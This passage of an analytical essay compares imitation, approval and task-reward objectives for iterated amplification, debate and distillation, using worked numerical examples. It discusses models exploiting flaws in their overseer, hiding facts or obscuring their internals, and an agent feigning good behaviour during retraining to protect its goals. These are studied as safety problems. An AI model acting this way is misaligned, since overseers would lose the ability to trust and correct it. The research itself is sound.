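| 1 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.722 |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.724 |
| 3 | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.294 |
| 4 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.001 |

Each round multiplies the effective size of the search by ten, so three rounds amount to picking the best of a thousand original recommendations. True value rises and then collapses, much as it did when the penalty on an approval-trained model weakened. A developer who wants imitation to stay dominant therefore has to limit how the overseer searches as well as set the loss weights.

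The table assumes that the overseer never learns to spot the invented cost figure. If the human and the model's copies began to catch it after the second round and rated such recommendations at 0, further search would favour the better plan instead. Saunders similarly hoped that the overseer could spend more effort checking each new answer as the number of answers grows, or reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He acknowledged that someone still had to work out and demonstrate such robustness.

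Telling people to search only a little also has a drawback, since a single round of search in the example raised the better plan's share from 9.9% to 64.1%. Saunders thought this restriction might be hard to combine with high ability, and that nobody had yet worked out what a safe limited search looks like. He favoured imitation wherever people can split a problem up without searching, with approval as the fallback. But he worried that many problems can't be split up this way, including finding better ways to split questions than people already know.

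## The case for letting the overseer's approval dominate

William Saunders regarded approval as a fallback for problems that people can't split up without searching. Christiano and Ought, a research group that ran question-splitting experiments with human participants, came to prefer approval as the default. Amplification makes the overseer more capable each round, so the overseer will eventually give answers the model is too weak to copy. Christiano argues that imitation then stops being a safe choice, because the training loss doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from serious ones.

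### When the student can't copy the teacher

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat" agent, which predicts what its user would do and does it. He thinks the usual complaints about it are weak. For example, a person who is bad at steering a robot arm can get help from another AI that handles the basic motions, much as an amplified overseer gets help from copies of the model. He also sees the appeal of an agent that never does anything its user wouldn't do.

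His counterexample is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. In 95% of attempts the person succeeds in about 3 seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't move that fast. It can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds, which the person never does, or fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

By most natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Let s be the share of trials in which the robot stacks slowly. The probability that the robot and the person do the same thing is 0.05(1 − s), which is highest when s is zero. KL(robot‖person) is log 20, or about 3.0, when s is zero, and infinite otherwise. The imitation loss is also lowest when s is zero. Suppose the robot can give quick success a probability of at most 0.1%. Beyond that, it can't reduce the loss on the 95% of trials in which the person succeeds,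 so it minimises the total loss by giving the other 99.9% to failure. By contrast, if an overseer rates a proposed slow stack 9 and a proposed collapse 0, the average rating is 9s, and the robot learns to stack slowly every time.

Christiano wrote the essay mainly with amplified overseers in mind, and the same thing can happen with written answers. Suppose Amp(M) answers the transit question with a verdict, "tram" or "bus", followed by 60 words of explanation. The next model can learn to work out the verdict or to match the overseer's prose, but not both. Guessing the verdict adds log 2, or 0.69, to the imitation loss, while matching the prose lowers the loss by 0.05 per word, or 3.0 in total. Imitation loss is lower for a model that matches the prose and guesses the verdict than for one that works out the verdict and writes clumsily. Approval can favor the second model. If the overseer rates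 a correct verdict 8 in polished prose and 7 in clumsy prose, and a wrong verdict 2, the second model gets 7 and the first averages 5.

A developer could fix this example by giving the verdict more than 4.3 times its normal weight in the loss. But the developer would have to know in advance which words matter, and in a long answer they could be anywhere. One commenter suggested a loss based on distance, which would treat a slow success as close to a quick one. That would work for blocks, but nobody has a good measure of distance between written arguments.

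This weakens the safety case for imitation, which relied on models getting close to the minimum loss. By the bound given earlier, a model whose loss stays 0.69 above the minimum could invent figures in up to half of its answers.

Developers already limit imitation for a related reason. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Jason Wei describes using imitation to get a model to succeed occasionally, then training it on its own attempts because its strengths differ from people's. He is writing about rewards from an environment, so his experience is stronger evidence against prolonged imitation than for approval.

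### Approval-directed agents

Christiano proposed an alternative in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

The weaker of the agent, Arthur, and his overseer, Hugh, limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh would consider a blunder, Arthur won't play it. Even so, Hugh can get far more done this way than by acting himself. Arthur predicts most of Hugh's ratings instead of asking for them, so Hugh can oversee many agents at once, and Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate a decision after spending hours on it with a team of assistants. Hugh can also rate small steps, such as which lines of play to examine, and billions of well-chosen small steps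 could add up to better chess than he can play.

Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to fail gracefully. If the overseer is bored and rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes lazy rather than hostile, and the overseer soon notices. An agent with a wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the mistake. This argument is stronger for careless ratings than for consistently biased ones. An overseer who always overrates confident cost estimates will get confident cost estimates, and may not notice anything wrong.

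Christiano recognised that Arthur might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because Hugh misunderstands them. He proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Hugh would rate the step "look for something that will confuse Hugh" poorly, so Arthur wouldn't take it. This requires control over how the agent thinks, which ordinary training on ratings doesn't provide.

The scale of the ratings matters as well, because an overseer who only marks answers right or wrong trains the model to accept small risks of disaster. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse,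 Arthur takes the detour.

*Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* keeps approval-directed agents but rejects amplification as a way to build them. Byrnes raises two unsolved problems. An AI that judges its own plans by human approval may need billions or trillions of evaluations, so it needs a learned substitute for the human, and nobody knows what happens when the substitute's evaluations differ from the human's. The substitute is also limited to what the human knows, so it can't evaluate a plan built on concepts no human has thought of. Amplification is supposed to solve the second problem by raising the overseer's ability along with the model's, but Byrnes doesn't believe this would work.

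### Whether judging is easier than demonstrating

Ought's participants originally did a task, such as listing all the nouns in a sentence, by splitting it into parts, solving them and combining the results. In March 2019 Ought switched to "factored evaluation", in which participants split up the work of judging an answer. They might decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the noun task.

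Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons for the switch. First, if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there's no need to rebuild those answers from small steps. Second, checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Third, splitting up any interesting task took extremely large trees of work. Fourth, a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs some measure of how far off it is, which the demonstration doesn't provide, whereas an evaluation can serve directly as a reward. The fourth reason, which is also the argument of *Against mimicry*, is the strongest.

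The argument about tree size held up worst. Ought tested factored evaluation on questions about music reviews, with a judge who could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them tried to convince the judge of a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a new judge then had to choose between the experts' answers to each one. Quotes from the review had to be genuine. One extreme tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

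A later experiment used short arguments about film reviews and showed each participant only one step. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020), participants caught some invalid arguments by spotting implausible steps, but they disagreed so often that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of amplification proposals, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no more recent update from Ought. It remains unclear whether the difficulty came from evaluation itself or from asking people to judge steps without context.

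The Sudoku comparison also has limits. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from computer science. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Sudoku belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists define as having easily checked solutions, so it can't show that checking is easy elsewhere.

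An overseer can also reject every program it can't confirm, an option the counterexample leaves out. That would exclude many good programs, but the model could learn to write ones that are easy to check. Helpers can also narrow the gap. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike notes that people are bad at finding bugs in a large code base but much better at confirming a bug once a model has pointed it out. This only works for faults that some helper can find, so it doesn't help with an invented cost figure that all the copies of the model accept.

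### The training procedure

In Christiano's default version of amplification with reinforcement learning, the model M samples two answers to a question. The human decides which is better, asking copies of M subquestions such as whether a cost figure has a source. Training then makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely. M learns to answer the subquestions through the same kind of comparison.

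An answer's expected reward is its probability of beating another answer from the same model. With the original probabilities in the transit example, and ties counted as half a win, the sound recommendation wins 45% of the time, the better one 95%, and the worthless one almost always. As the better recommendation becomes more common, it is more often compared with itself, so its win rate falls towards 50%, while the worthless one still beats it every time. Comparisons, like quantilizers, use only the order of two ratings and not the size of the gap between them, but a quantilizer also limits how much more likely an answer can become.

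Training rarely reaches mistakes deep in the tree. If every question has three subquestions and training follows one random branch, it reaches a particular subquestion five levels down once in 243 runs on average. Christiano considers this the main argument for debate, where an opponent who knows about the mistake can steer the discussion towards it.

William_S compared two update rules. Let Y be the question and X an answer from the set D of possible answers. p(X) is the probability that M answers Y with X, and R(X) is Amp(M)'s rating of X. X* is the highest-rated answer found so far. ∇ is the direction of change in M's parameters that increases the quantity after it fastest.

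| | Imitate the best answer found | REINFORCE on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tried | M's own answer, then a number of samples from D | One sample from M |
| Overseer's task | Rate each answer and keep the best as X* | Rate the sample |
| Update | ∇p(X*) | R(X) · ∇log p(X) |
| Learns faster when | Human data give M a good start, so it needn't explore | Human data are poor, or M can't reproduce them exactly |

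REINFORCE can only learn from answers that M already produces. If M gives the better recommendation 9.9% of the time, it appears about once in ten samples. If M gives it once in a million times, training may need a million samples before it appears, whereas a person could demonstrate it immediately. Searching D at random is practical for a video game with a handful of moves, but there are more than 10^141 strings of fewer than 100 letters and spaces. The imitation rule therefore depends on a good starting point for written answers.

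Christiano, who usually has reinforcement learning in mind for distillation, added that REINFORCE needs a baseline, an estimate of the rating M would normally get. If sound recommendations earn 6 and better ones earn 8, both ratings are positive, so training on any sample makes that sample more likely. With nine sound recommendations for every better one, the average rating is 6.2. Subtracting this average as the baseline turns the ratings into −0.2 and +1.8, so training directly discourages the sound recommendation and its updates are less noisy.

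Saunders also suggested using different objectives for different questions. M could learn to answer "which plan is best?" from approval, and "how good is this recommendation?" by imitating the amplified human. That human might ask "what is the most useful thing to know about this plan's cost?", which M could again learn to answer from approval. Saunders hoped the system would learn to split up problems better than people do, but warned that it might behave very differently from the people who gave the original demonstrations.

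### What long training does to a flawed overseer

Training on approval in every round produces the tree that worries Hubinger, in which people alternate with models that seek their approval. He adds that each model seeks approval from a different person with different helpers, so showing that one model is safe provides little evidence about the rest. Because approval rewards M for fooling the human, M may also learn to hide facts or make its internal workings harder to inspect. Hubinger sees a possible benefit too, since models trained to give helpful information might make the overseer better at spotting problems. But he warns that approval will look more successful than it is if bad ideas take a long time to be exposed. A transit plan whose results take a decade to appear would be one example.

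*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) subjectively rates how likely a model is to exploit the AI helper used to align it. It rates imitative amplification as medium risk overall, since the model has a high ability to exploit the helper but a low incentive to do so. When approval dominates, that incentive is no longer low.

Wei Dai made the objection more concrete in a comment on Saunders's post. If the overseer has any exploitable flaw, long enough training will eventually sample an answer that exploits it. If one answer in a million exploits a flaw, the chance that none of ten million samples does is about one in 22,000. Once sampled, the answer gets a high rating, the update makes it more likely, and M ends up giving it most of the time.

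Saunders agreed, but thought imitation had the same problem. Whether the ever more careful checking he hoped for would work depends on how fast the overseer's care grows. Suppose the probability that the nth answer gets past the overseer by exploiting a flaw is ε/n², where ε is the probability for the first answer. The expected number of such answers then stays below 1.65ε however long training lasts. If the probability falls only as ε/n, the expected number grows without limit, though slowly.

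Wei Dai suspected that reward gaming was rare in early experiments only because they used little computation. The exploits researchers now find in software tasks fit that suspicion, though they involve task rewards rather than an overseer's approval.

Christiano's simplest reply was to keep the model close to an attempted imitation of the overseer, with a KL constraint or something like a quantilizer. He called such measures tricky but possibly helpful, though they bring back part of the original problem. If the robot's imitation-trained reference policy stacks slowly 1% of the time and otherwise fails, and the overseer rates slow stacking 0.9 higher than failure, the KL penalty β has to fall below about 0.2 before the robot succeeds more often than it fails. If the reference policy never stacks slowly, no penalty is weak enough. A model that imitates poorly therefore needs more freedom to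 depart from the reference policy, and that freedom also lets it exploit the overseer.

His more fundamental reply was that the overseer has to be secure anyway. Searching many actions for the one with the highest rating is a good algorithm, and he thinks a competitive system will need it after training too. The people in the tree also search, and amplification strengthens their searching. The transit example supports this, since an overseer who picked the best of ten recommendations in each round ended up with the worthless one even though approval had no weight in the loss. Christiano therefore saw little benefit in avoiding reinforcement learning.

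Wei Dai answered that the two kinds of search aren't equally dangerous. An overseer who searches knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to consider and which kinds to avoid. Reinforcement learning's search is "dumb", and its designers have to choose safeguards in advance for every situation. In the transit example, stopping after two rounds would have avoided the collapse in true value, so the distinction matters, provided the overseer can tell when to stop. The overseer couldn't tell from the ratings alone, because they keep rising.

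### Meeting halfway

Another of Christiano's replies gives the overseer a reason to behave in ways the model can copy. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and an AI evaluator, Eva, guesses who made which attempt. Each tries to pass for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task.

In the block-stacking example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly. Eva could then identify every collapse as Arthur's, so Arthur could only pass for Hugh by stacking slowly too. Arthur would end up doing the task well even though nothing in its training rewards performance. Only Hugh tries to achieve a good result, which makes a carefully engineered disaster less likely.

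The method works only for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the combined system can't move. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him from Arthur, so Eva must be able to explain its guesses or give him detailed feedback. Experience with similar adversarial training suggests that Eva and Arthur need to stay roughly equal in ability. A system trained this way may be weaker than either Hugh or Arthur, so it still needs repeated rounds of amplification to improve. Christiano was less sure that these would work here than with ordinary approval.

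### Making the overseer harder to attack

Christiano mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification, which combines people into a group that is harder to corrupt than any one member. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating. Random lapses are easier to deal with, because a large group can outvote a member who has one bad day in a million. But a clever argument that corrupts one person will also corrupt every copy of that person who sees it.

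The plan is to break each question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack. Christiano measures a question's complexity as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a person asked to make up random questions would produce Q. He assumes that half the time the person thinks of a random question and then picks one of its subquestions. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion's probability is at least 1/32 of the total probability of the questions that lead to it. Suppose "What does a kilometre of tram track cost?" can arise from 40 equally likely questions about different cities. It is then at least 40/32 times as likely as any one of them, so it counts as simpler. A message written to corrupt the overseer of one particular city's plan would be much rarer, and splitting it up should leave only ordinary pieces.

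People can partly test whether simple questions are safe. Ten people working full time, each writing a question every 30 seconds, could try about two million in a year. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10^30.

Splitting questions this finely makes the system less capable. If no translator may see a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may only be able to advise people to use a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept this if large enough groups of the restricted overseers could still learn to use outside expertise. Wei Dai objected that splitting up tasks is like programming, so the people doing it can introduce new flaws. Christiano acknowledged that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that come from the human, not those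 that come from the learning process. He later added that his original splitting procedure could not work on its own.

### A teacher who simplifies

Wei Dai proposed keeping imitation and making the overseer a better teacher. An adult teaching a child gives simpler answers than they would give a colleague. The overseer could likewise raise the difficulty until the model stops learning well, back off, and then look for a different improvement that the model can learn. Dai said he got no reply to this suggestion.

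It does meet the objection in *Against mimicry* wherever the model can give a good answer. The person with the blocks would stack them slowly, as in meeting halfway but without the evaluator. The difficulty is knowing when the model has stopped learning what matters. In the transit case, the imitation loss would keep falling while the model learned the overseer's prose style but only guessed the verdict. To notice this, the overseer would have to read and judge the model's answers. That judgement would influence what the overseer demonstrates next, but the model would not be trained to get higher ratings.

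## The case for adding task reward to the mixture

Imitation and approval limit a model to what its overseer can demonstrate or judge. Task reward loosens this limit because it depends only on results. The main argument for adding task reward is that a safe training method will matter little if other developers can build much stronger models without that method. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (Kokotajlo, 2019) raised this problem with the researchers working on amplification.

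### Too weak or already misaligned

"Prosaic" alignment is the attempt to make AI safe using existing kinds of training. Kokotajlo conjectured that the strongest AI will combine the best algorithms, objectives and training environments, and that a system missing any of these will fall far behind.

Suppose the best route to general intelligence were practice on a huge variety of video games. Developers who want an honest debater could train one from scratch on debates before human judges, but it would probably be bad at finding the truth about complex topics. They could instead train an agent on the games until it was about as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 80, then retrain it to debate. By then the agent might have its own goals and behave well during retraining only to protect them. Kokotajlo concluded that competitive safety schemes would have to create misaligned systems deliberately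 and then try to repair them.

He saw two ways a safe system could fail to compete. It could cost much more than an unsafe one of equal ability or, what worried him more, it could arrive later, leaving a period when only the unsafe kind exists.

A commenter, John Maxwell, objected that Kokotajlo had shown only that misaligned agents might arise by accident, not that developers had to create them. Kokotajlo then softened the claim, saying that if the best AI came from predicting text, and predicting text didn't produce agents, retraining would have no hostile goals to overcome. He doubted this at the time, but later commented that he should have been less doubtful. It seemed true enough in practice, he wrote, since pretrained language models probably aren't agents and probably don't understand their own situation.

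That makes the starting point much less dangerous. But his comment covers only pretrained models, and developers now follow pretraining with long reinforcement learning on tasks, which is closer to the training in his original example.

### An agent and a question-answerer that learn together

Hubinger responded to the dilemma by betting on language modelling, as he did in his case for imitation. Christiano doubted that a model could compete by maximising the probability of existing text or human demonstrations, and he didn't think amplification had to rely on this. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, he proposed training an agent and a question-answerer at the same time, so that the question-answerer always "knows everything the agent knows".

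If the two share parameters θ, training can minimise

L_task(θ) + w · L_answers(θ),

where the first term falls as the agent earns more task reward, the second falls as the answers improve, and w is the weight on answering. Each update then affects both abilities. Suppose an agent learns to run a simulated transit network for the most first-year passengers, and discovers that free travel fills the trams. The overseer can ask what will happen when free travel ends, and the question-answerer can draw on whatever the agent has learned about passengers.

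Christiano expected that if developers trained the agent first and added question-answering afterwards, the answers would be less intelligent than the agent's actions, because they couldn't use the patterns the agent had learned from its main objective. An overseer relying on those answers couldn't construct a good reward or specify which behaviour would be catastrophic.

Kokotajlo asked whether this would be competitive, since AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, might have been much weaker if it had also needed to learn to answer questions. Christiano replied that one could ask the same about retraining AlphaStar afterwards, and that both were empirical questions. One is whether a model that plays and answers questions needs to be only slightly larger than one that just plays. He called this a key premise of the whole project and thought it reasonably likely, because the model only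 has to report what it has already learned. The other is whether joint training can find such a model with only slightly more training time, which he thought it probably could.

Even if joint training takes few extra resources, sharing knowledge doesn't make the answers honest. L_answers still has to be based on some training signal, such as imitation or approval. If the overseer believes that passengers will stay after the fares return and rates answers accordingly, the question-answerer gets the best ratings by agreeing, whatever the agent has learned. Joint training gives the overseer a better-informed question-answerer, but it can still fail in the ways that imitation and approval fail.

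### A debate between amplified models

In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Hubinger took up Christiano's idea of an extra reward and proposed getting it from debate. Ordinary debate sets two copies of a model against each other. Hubinger's debaters are copies of Amp(M), so each argument comes partly from a human. For the transit question, one round of training might go as follows:

1. Amp(M) argues for the bus plan, on the grounds that tram track would cost twice as much.
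2. Amp(M) considers whether this is a sufficient answer and decides that it isn't.
3. Another copy of Amp(M) argues for trams, pointing out that the track figure has no source.
4. Amp(M) decides that the debate can stop, then judges whether the even-numbered arguments were more helpful than the odd-numbered ones. Here the even side wins.

The debate's history also records how Amp(M) arrived at each argument, so a debater can use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for deception by its opponent. The procedure involves the human only when that seems worthwhile, to save human time.

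M then trains on a combination of signals. With the simplest way of combining them, a weighted sum, it minimises

D − λR + κC.

D is the distance between M's own answers and those of Amp(M). R is 1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side. C is a penalty for catastrophic behaviour, computed by having the overseer look for kinds of situation in which M might behave that way. The weights λ and κ set how much winning and avoiding catastrophe count relative to imitation.

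R is a task reward in that M earns it by winning a game, but Amp(M) also judges the game. If all the copies of M accept an invented cost figure, the side that uses it can win. The verdict is therefore not an independent check on the overseer, as a count of passengers in a tram would be. Debate does give the other side a reason to look for the fault.

Shah, commenting on the post, could think of two reasons for adding reinforcement learning. It may suit a task such as an Atari game well, so that the model quickly learns useful concepts. Or the model may be unable to imitate perfectly, in which case imitation can reward the wrong behaviour, as it did for the block-stacking robot. Hubinger confirmed that he had the second reason in mind.

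### Sliding between amplification and debate

The set of weights is one of the procedure's two controls. Annealing λ to zero leaves imitation, while annealing the imitation loss to zero leaves debate.

The other control is the length of the debate. If Amp(M) always stops after one argument, there is no counterargument and the procedure is pure imitative amplification. If it continues with probability c after each argument, the average debate has 1/(1 − c) arguments, which is two when c is 0.5 and ten when c is 0.9. Hubinger liked that this control adjusts itself. When amplification gives good answers, Amp(M) stops at once, and when it doesn't, the debate continues. Developers can also force c towards zero late in training, so that the procedure ends at HCH however it started.

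This lets a developer use reward temporarily. M can learn from winning debates, including from arguments no human would have thought of, and still finish training on an objective whose optimum Hubinger considered comparatively safe. He thought the result was about as likely as pure imitation to be outer aligned at optimum. He called it "quite questionable" whether the result would be inner aligned, and said this would depend on how good the transparency tools are.

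The self-adjusting control is weakest where debate would help most. The overseer asks for another argument if they notice that the track figure has no source, but if they find the figure convincing, they declare the answer sufficient and the opponent who might have exposed it never gets a turn. Requiring at least two arguments per debate would help, but it would mean giving up pure amplification. Another commenter pointed out the opposite problem, that with a weak M the overseer might never be satisfied and the debate might never end.

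### Shah's rock-paper-scissors objection

The case for debate rests on game theory. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, training a model against itself should lead to an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy. Researchers can then study the equilibrium and ignore how training reaches it. Shah objected that in Hubinger's version the arguments pass through humans, who don't behave as though they are playing such a game.

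His example is a model that advises a human on rock-paper-scissors. The human dislikes paper, so a third of the time that the model recommends it, the human plays rock instead. For the human to play each move equally often, the model has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The reward therefore favours advice that differs from what the human does, while the imitation loss pushes the model to match the human.

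The example shows how much the two objectives differ. The last column gives the average score per game for an opponent who knows the human's habits, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Model's advice | Rock, paper, scissors advised | Rock, paper, scissors played | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects for the bias | 17%, 50%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 |
| All moves equally | 33%, 33%, 33% | 44%, 22%, 33% | 0.11 |
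| Copies the row above | 44%, 22%, 33% | 52%, 15%, 33% | 0.19 |
| Keeps copying indefinitely | 67%, 0%, 33% | 67%, 0%, 33% | 0.33 |

Each round of imitation cuts the model's probability of playing paper by a third. The human passes the model's advice on unchanged only when the advice never includes paper. The equilibrium does include paper, so no model can both match this human perfectly and play the equilibrium.

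Shah himself suggested a possible defence, which was that any human trusted enough to take part in amplification should improve the model's answers. Hubinger said this was roughly his view. He mostly wanted training to end at amplification, so he wasn't very worried if the debate equilibrium shifted along the way. For developers who anneal towards debate instead, he expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly identical in most cases, which would recover the equilibrium.

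That is a reasonable answer if people's mistakes are random and more discussion removes them. But the human in the example has a consistent bias, so M and Amp(M) do become identical, but at the wrong strategy. Task reward penalizes losing, which pushes the model to correct the bias in a way imitation can't. This works only because the rules of the game, not the biased human, determine who wins.

### How developers mix the signals now

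Current developers rarely use Hubinger's kind of joint objective. They train on different signals in stages, starting with imitation (supervised fine-tuning on example answers) and then moving to reinforcement learning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two kinds of reward that correspond closely to task reward and approval. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer against a known solution. For open-ended questions, developers write a rubric of explicit criteria, and a language model judges the answer on each one. The combined score is a form of approval with a model as the overseer, and it depends heavily on how good the judge is.

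Even when an answer can be checked, developers must decide how much weight to give correctness relative to other things they may care about, such as style, consistency or length. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and an extra thousand words of reasoning raise the chance of being correct from 80% to 85%. The model learns to write them only if the length penalty is below 0.05 per thousand words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes using different length penalties to produce versions that reason for different amounts of time.

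DeepSeek first trains specialist models in separate domains, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Rules and test cases supply the reward where possible. For tasks that are hard to check, the model that writes the answers also scores them against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities. This requires only a small set of human annotations, and DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust.

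This is the closest these recipes come to Christiano's joint training, since the judge has access to everything the writer has learned. It also shares the weakness of an overseer whose helpers are copies of the model, because a false belief will affect both the recommendation and the score.

Other developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, follow a similar order. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) starts from one fine-tuned model and uses reinforcement learning to produce experts in seven areas, including human preference, mathematics, code and tool use. The developers then distil these experts into a single general model. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to third-party notes, this produced nine experts, which then taught the final model.

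*K2-Horizon* (2026) also trains separate experts, to avoid spending time stabilising reinforcement learning on many domains at once. Each separate run needs less computing power, and different teams can do the runs on different clusters with their own settings. The paper then merges the experts' parameters and treats the work as preparation for mixed training later.

Their choice somewhat supports Kokotajlo's worry that training on everything at once takes a lot of resources. The comparison is imperfect, because mathematics and tool use have less in common than playing StarCraft and answering questions about StarCraft. Many of the resources also seem to go into engineering and organisation, which Christiano's two questions about model size and training time don't cover.

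### What the weights mean when experts teach one model

*DeepSeek-V4* replaced the mixed reinforcement learning of its predecessor with distillation from more than ten experts. The new model, the student, writes its own answers and learns to give them the probabilities that the experts would. Training minimises

Σ wᵢ · KL(p‖eᵢ),

where p is the student's distribution over answers, eᵢ is that of expert i, and wᵢ is the expert's weight, which usually reflects its importance. DeepSeek found that estimating this from single sampled words gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable, so it compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary at each step.

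If the weights add up to 1, the best student's probabilities are proportional to

e₁^w₁ · e₂^w₂ · e₃^w₃ · …

Now suppose, as an idealisation, that each expert started from the same reference policy q and reached the optimum for its own reward rᵢ under the same KL penalty β. Its probabilities are then proportional to q·exp(rᵢ/β), and multiplying the experts together gives

q · exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ/β).

This is also the optimum for training a single model on the weighted average of the rewards. So in the ideal case, training separate experts and then distilling them with weights produces the same model as mixed training, and the weights on the experts act as weights on the rewards.

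The reference policy can also serve as a teacher, as an expert whose reward is always zero. In the transit example, the model trained on approval with β = 0.05 gave the worthless recommendation 32.1% of the time. If that model and the original imitator teach a student with equal weight, the student behaves exactly like a model trained with β = 0.1. It gives the worthless recommendation 3.2% of the time, and average true value rises from 0.524 to 0.667. A developer who has optimized an expert too strongly for its reward can therefore undo some of the damage during distillation, provided the problem has been noticed and the imitator is still available.

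In practice, experts are not trained all the way to the optimum, and they have different starting points. DeepSeek also intends the student to follow the mathematics expert on mathematics and the coding expert on programming, rather than an average of the two. That works for questions that clearly belong to one domain. But a transit recommendation combines cost calculations that a program can check with value judgements that it can't, so the weights between experts would matter there.

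DeepSeek reports that mixed reinforcement learning and parameter merging (the method in *K2-Horizon*) often lose some of the experts' performance, and that distillation avoids this in practice.

In the final stage of these recipes, the model imitates experts that were trained with rewards, so its ideal limit is a compromise between those experts' policies, not HCH. Hubinger's proposal goes in the opposite direction, using reward early and gradually replacing it with an overseer that includes a human. Some developers do keep a small imitation loss on selected examples during reinforcement learning, but mainly to stop the model forgetting what it learned from them.

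### What a correct final answer can hide

A reward for the final answer gives the same credit to good reasoning and to mistakes that happen to produce the right answer. A model estimating the cost of a tram line might leave out a £20 million depot and count £20 million of track twice. The total is right, so the reward reinforces both errors. If the model repeats them for another city, where the depot and the double-counted track differ in cost, its estimate will be wrong.

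In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step of the reasoning, using school-level problems. Training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on the steps, and took less labelling. But to get correct reasoning as well, they needed feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that reproduced such feedback. Their best results cut wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

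The models were far weaker than today's, so the percentages matter less now than the difference between the two measures. That difference is particularly important for amplification because the overseer reads the copies' reasoning to decide what to ask next. A breakdown of costs that reaches the right total by chance can cause errors in every later step that relies on it. Final-answer rewards leave more room for reward hacking when agents act over many steps.

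### Deep Cogito's version of iterated amplification

The company Deep Cogito says it trains its released models by iterated distillation and amplification. In its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), amplification means using more computation on a question, for example by reasoning for longer, checking answers or sampling several of them. Distillation then trains the model to reach the improved result more directly, and the cycle repeats. The company presented five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and said a small team had developed them in about 75 days. It reported that the largest outperformed Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters.

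Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to a model with 671 billion parameters and added a training signal for the reasoning itself. The model matched the performance of a version of DeepSeek R1 while using reasoning chains that were 60% shorter. Deep Cogito had spent less than $3.5 million training all eight of its models up to that point. Its *Introducing Cogito v2.1* likewise credits process supervision for the model's short reasoning. Uesato and colleagues used feedback on steps to find faulty reasoning, whereas Deep Cogito mainly describes using it to discourage wandering reasoning, and a shorter chain can still contain an invented figure.

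This is Cotra's loop without the human H, or roughly A ← Distill(Amplify(A)). The company presents this as an advantage, because the overseer's intelligence no longer limits the model's, and also calls the method an alignment strategy. But the safety argument for iterated amplification depends on H. Without people, HCH is no longer the ideal limit, and Hubinger's reasons for trusting it don't apply.

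Deep Cogito cites AlphaGo as a model for its approach, but says it uses the method in all domains, including those with nothing like the rules of Go to verify an answer. In those domains, the selection process limits how good the improved answer can be. If amplification means sampling ten transit recommendations and keeping the one the model rates highest, the earlier calculation applies, in which the worthless recommendation dominated by the fourth round.

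Both preview announcements report benchmark scores for ability but no alignment tests. The European Open Source AI Index found downloadable parameters for Cogito v2.1 but no training code, so outsiders can't see which losses the company used or how it weighted them.

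## The case for approval with foresight and short-sighted training

Task reward can teach a model plans that its overseer would never have thought of. Some of these plans achieve more than the overseer hoped for, while others only score well, and the overseer may be unable to tell which are which. The usual remedy is to change the reward after noticing bad behaviour, which doesn't help when nobody notices. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method for this situation called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. It therefore rewards planning ahead only when the overseer expects the plan to be useful.

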